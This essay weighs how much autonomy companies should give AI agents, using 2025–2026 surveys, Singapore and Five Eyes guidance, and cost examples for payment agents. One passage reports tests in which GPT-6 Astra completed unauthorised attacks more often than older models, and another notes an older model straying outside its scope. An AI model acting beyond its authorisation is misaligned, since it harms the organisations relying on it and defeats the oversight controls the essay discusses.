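McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents from companies with revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 percent. The shares within any single function were much lower, from 12 percent in IT to 3 percent in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. These figures don't measure how often a person approves what the agents do.

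Only 37 percent of respondents attributed operating profit to any kind of AI, about the same as the year before. The 6 percent who reported the largest benefits were more likely to have worked out when a person needs to check a model's output. Good review may have helped them, but this group had only 92 respondents and also differed from the rest in budgets and leadership.

*Stop scaling agentic AI on operating models built for control* (Daher, Fersht and Biswas, 2026) reports a survey of 505 decision makers at companies among the world's 2,000 largest. The research firm HFS conducted the study with Infosys, an IT services company that sells a product for what it calls "governed autonomy". Sixty percent said their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks, and 12 percent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. In their own work, 56 percent would delegate routine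 data analysis, but only 18 percent would delegate decision support in complex situations.

Companies may be less cautious than the 60 percent figure suggests. It includes 31 percent whose agents handle several steps, which the questionnaire illustrated with processing an invoice and routing it for approval. Many of these companies may therefore already have reached the "prepare" stage.

A second HFS survey, conducted with the outsourcing company Genpact, covered 545 senior executives at large companies (HFS Research, 2026). Nearly 80 percent kept agents in assisted or supervised modes, and 22 percent were comfortable with broader autonomy.

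The best-known figure is that only 6 percent of companies fully trust agents to run core business processes. It comes from a July 2025 survey of 603 *Harvard Business Review* readers involved in technology decisions, all from organisations that had at least considered using agents. Another 43 percent trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, 39 percent with supervised or non-core work, and 8 percent not at all. Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR*, points out that the sponsors were Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. In the report's foreword, Workato's chief information officer uses the 6 percent figure to argue for the kind of product his company sells.

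The survey question measured an attitude, so it does not show how much companies rely on agents. The standard was also demanding, since one example of a core process was source-to-pay, which runs from choosing a supplier to paying it. A company that let an agent pay small invoices on its own but left supplier selection to staff might well have answered that it did not fully trust agents. The survey predates GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the other models of 2026, so the share could have changed a good deal since.

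Forecasts are even weaker evidence. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, the research firm Gartner predicted in August 2025 that 40 percent of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5 percent in 2025. Even if the prediction is correct, an application can include an agent that nobody uses. People in the field have overestimated the speed of change before. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14 percent of the 2026 respondents said it had.

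### Official guidance

Singapore launched a governance framework for agents in January 2026 and revised it on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Infocomm Media Development Authority issued Updated Model AI Governance Framework* (2026). The framework's four parts ask organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and enable users to act responsibly, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). It is voluntary and applies to companies that buy agents as well as those that build them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

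The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance gave stricter advice on 1 May. They recommend limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and, until standards mature, putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Read strictly, the limit rules out most invoice agents, because suppliers' bank details are sensitive.

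But the agencies also describe controls for high-impact actions, so they seem to expect some companies to use agents for them. They want a person to approve such actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. For the riskiest actions, they suggest requiring several agents to agree as well, though this may add little if all the agents use the same model. Companies could reasonably reconcile this advice by letting agents act alone on low-risk tasks and requiring approval for anything riskier. The agencies give no numerical threshold for "low-risk", so each company has to set its own.

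In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on using agents for cyber defence, recommending live monitoring, alerts, logs and a way to halt the agent. It also advised organisations to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*. Defending a network is not a low-risk task, so the Directorate does not seem to treat the May limit as absolute.

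NIST's work on agents' identities and permissions can help a company enforce its decisions about which tasks to delegate, but not make those decisions. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, covers risk decisions more generally, but NIST wrote it before companies used agents widely. The Five Eyes agencies list the framework as further reading.

### How much autonomy to grant

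Daher and colleagues argue for wider access on the grounds that autonomy develops through use, and that leaders who require constant human override keep agents confined even while deploying more of them. The decision rule partly supports their argument. If an agent makes 1,000 payments a day of $5,000 each and gets one in 2,000 wrong, reviewing every payment costs $4,000 a day and prevents only $1,500 in losses.

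A company learns little about an agent's rare errors if it doesn't review the agent's work. If an agent makes 1,000 payments and the company checks none of them, the company has hardly more evidence of the agent's reliability than it started with. Giving an agent wider access is easiest to justify when the company keeps checking a random sample of its work and a mistake would do little harm.

Advocates of strict containment assume that the agent will sometimes go wrong. Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI told Das and Aryan that the main challenge is to limit the damage from a wrong decision, for instance by using several specialised agents instead of one with full access. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, goes further and calls it a "really bad idea" to let systems act without supervision on plans written by language models, because the models' output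 is unpredictable and does not reliably follow norms.

One reply to Newport is that an agent's plans can be unpredictable without making its payments unpredictable. If the payment system rejects every payment that doesn't match an order and a delivery, it will block the worst payments however the agent reasons. This works only where someone can write such rules. Nobody has a fixed rule for when faulty desks justify withholding $30,000, so Newport's objection is much stronger in such cases. Strict containment may also tempt staff to lend the agent their own logins.

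Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the engineering company QBurst, thinks most companies should use cheaper and less capable models for now. He believes the way providers train models creates a conflict between capability and alignment. AISI's tests give him some support, since GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks more often than older models. Cheaper models could also reduce operating costs, which Tinkoff and colleagues found had limited AI use at about one in five respondents' organisations.

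But an older model can be worse at staying within its scope in office work, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in OpenAI's workplace tests. Weaker models may also make ordinary mistakes more often.

Suppose a weaker model gets one in 500 payments of $800 wrong, an average loss of $1.60 per payment. A stronger model gets one in 2,000 wrong, an average loss of $0.40, but each payment also carries a one-in-a-million chance that the model empties a $2 million account, which adds $2. The weaker model is cheaper, at $1.60 per payment against $2.40. But if the bank enforces a daily limit of $60,000, the rare failure adds only $0.06, and the stronger model's total falls to $0.46. With good permissions, the company may not need to give up the more capable model.

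A company could also wait. The standards for agents' identities are unfinished, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, and most respondents to McKinsey's survey attributed no operating profit to AI. Many companies may therefore lose little by waiting. In the *Harvard Business Review* survey, 10 percent of respondents said their organisation had considered agents and decided not to proceed.

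The best objection to waiting for standards is that the company will still have no evidence about its own work when they arrive. It will not know how often an agent misreads its suppliers' invoices or which old payments were wrong. Meanwhile, employees may start using agents privately, without any limits. The company could avoid much of this by running an agent at the "suggest" stage, with access to copies of invoices but no permission to pay them.
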